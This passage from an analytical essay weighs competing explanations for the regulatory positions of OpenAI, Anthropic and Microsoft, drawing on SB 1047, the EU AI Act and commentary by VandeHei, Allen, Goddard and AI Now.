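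Raising rivals' costs is the motive that fits the evidence least well, because all four companies accepted or proposed rules that would spare small developers. This counts against the suspicion that they wanted to crush start-ups. They may still have wanted growing competitors to face compliance costs after crossing a threshold that the leaders had crossed years earlier. The exemptions also do not show that the companies would help small firms at their own expense. In Brussels, they wanted to leave the duties for high-risk systems with the businesses that used their models, and many of those businesses were smaller than they were.

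Two explanations remain for Microsoft's conflicting positions on outside experts. If Smith's office approved the papers the company sent to European governments, that would suggest Microsoft deliberately told each audience something different. If the office never saw them, Brunsson's explanation would be more likely. Internal emails could settle the question, but outsiders don't have them.

Anthropic's motives are similarly hard to tell apart. Amodei said he had never read the federal draft, which supports the explanation that a department acted on its own, but he said so after the draft had embarrassed the company. Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts bill is harder to explain as empty talk, because legislators could still adopt the bill's evaluations, and Anthropic would then be bound by them. OpenAI would have to undergo the same evaluations, and there is no evidence that they would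 cost OpenAI more than Anthropic.

Altman stopped asking for licensing after a government hostile to regulation took office, even though models had become more capable between 2023 and 2025, which by his own reasoning strengthened the case for it. This suggests that politics influenced OpenAI's position more than the technology did. OpenAI's request for mandatory federal rules in September 2026 is harder to classify, because more capable models and the government's restrictions that summer both gave the company reasons to want legislation.

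The table's entry on organised hypocrisy at OpenAI needs a qualification. Altman called for licensing in Washington and criticised the EU Act in London within about a week, so a gap between departments can't explain that contrast. Such a gap might still explain the 2022 white paper, because nobody has shown whether Altman read it before OpenAI sent it to officials.

### A defence and an accusation

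The journalists Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen believe the companies' concern is sincere. In a December 2026 article quoted in Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026), they write that most businesses have always fought limits on competition, while Anthropic and OpenAI are now "begging for them". They conclude that the companies are admitting "they don't trust themselves, or each other, to control what they're building". Sincere concern explains something that the accusation of hypocrisy does not explain, which is why a company would give legislators a reason to restrict its products by warning publicly that they may become uncontrollable.

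The historical part of the argument is weaker. Barker describes how American railway companies began to favour federal regulation in the 1880s, after their own attempts to stop price wars had failed. They expected a regulator to limit competition and calm public anger, and believed they could block measures that hurt them. So asking for limits is not in itself unusual or unselfish. Taegan Goddard, who runs Political Wire, replied to VandeHei and Allen that the AI companies may just want to "block new competitors". He offered no evidence, and the companies' support for exemptions suggests otherwise.

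AI Now makes the most serious accusation, because it compares the companies' statements with their actions when a law could have passed. Fifteen months after Altman's Senate testimony, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which AI Now describes as a set of basic documentation and review duties for the largest companies and a narrow class of advanced models. Those duties were lighter than the licence Altman had requested. AI Now also criticises Anthropic, which first opposed the bill and later wrote that it was not certain, but that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

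The criticism of Anthropic is less convincing, because legislators had amended the bill in the meantime, partly in response to Anthropic's objections. OpenAI's opposition is harder to excuse, though it argued that the federal government should write such rules instead of the states. AI Now's political explanation also doesn't fit the dates very well, because OpenAI sent its objections in August 2024, before Donald Trump won the election. OpenAI's March 2025 request for preemption without binding federal rules is better evidence for AI Now's view.
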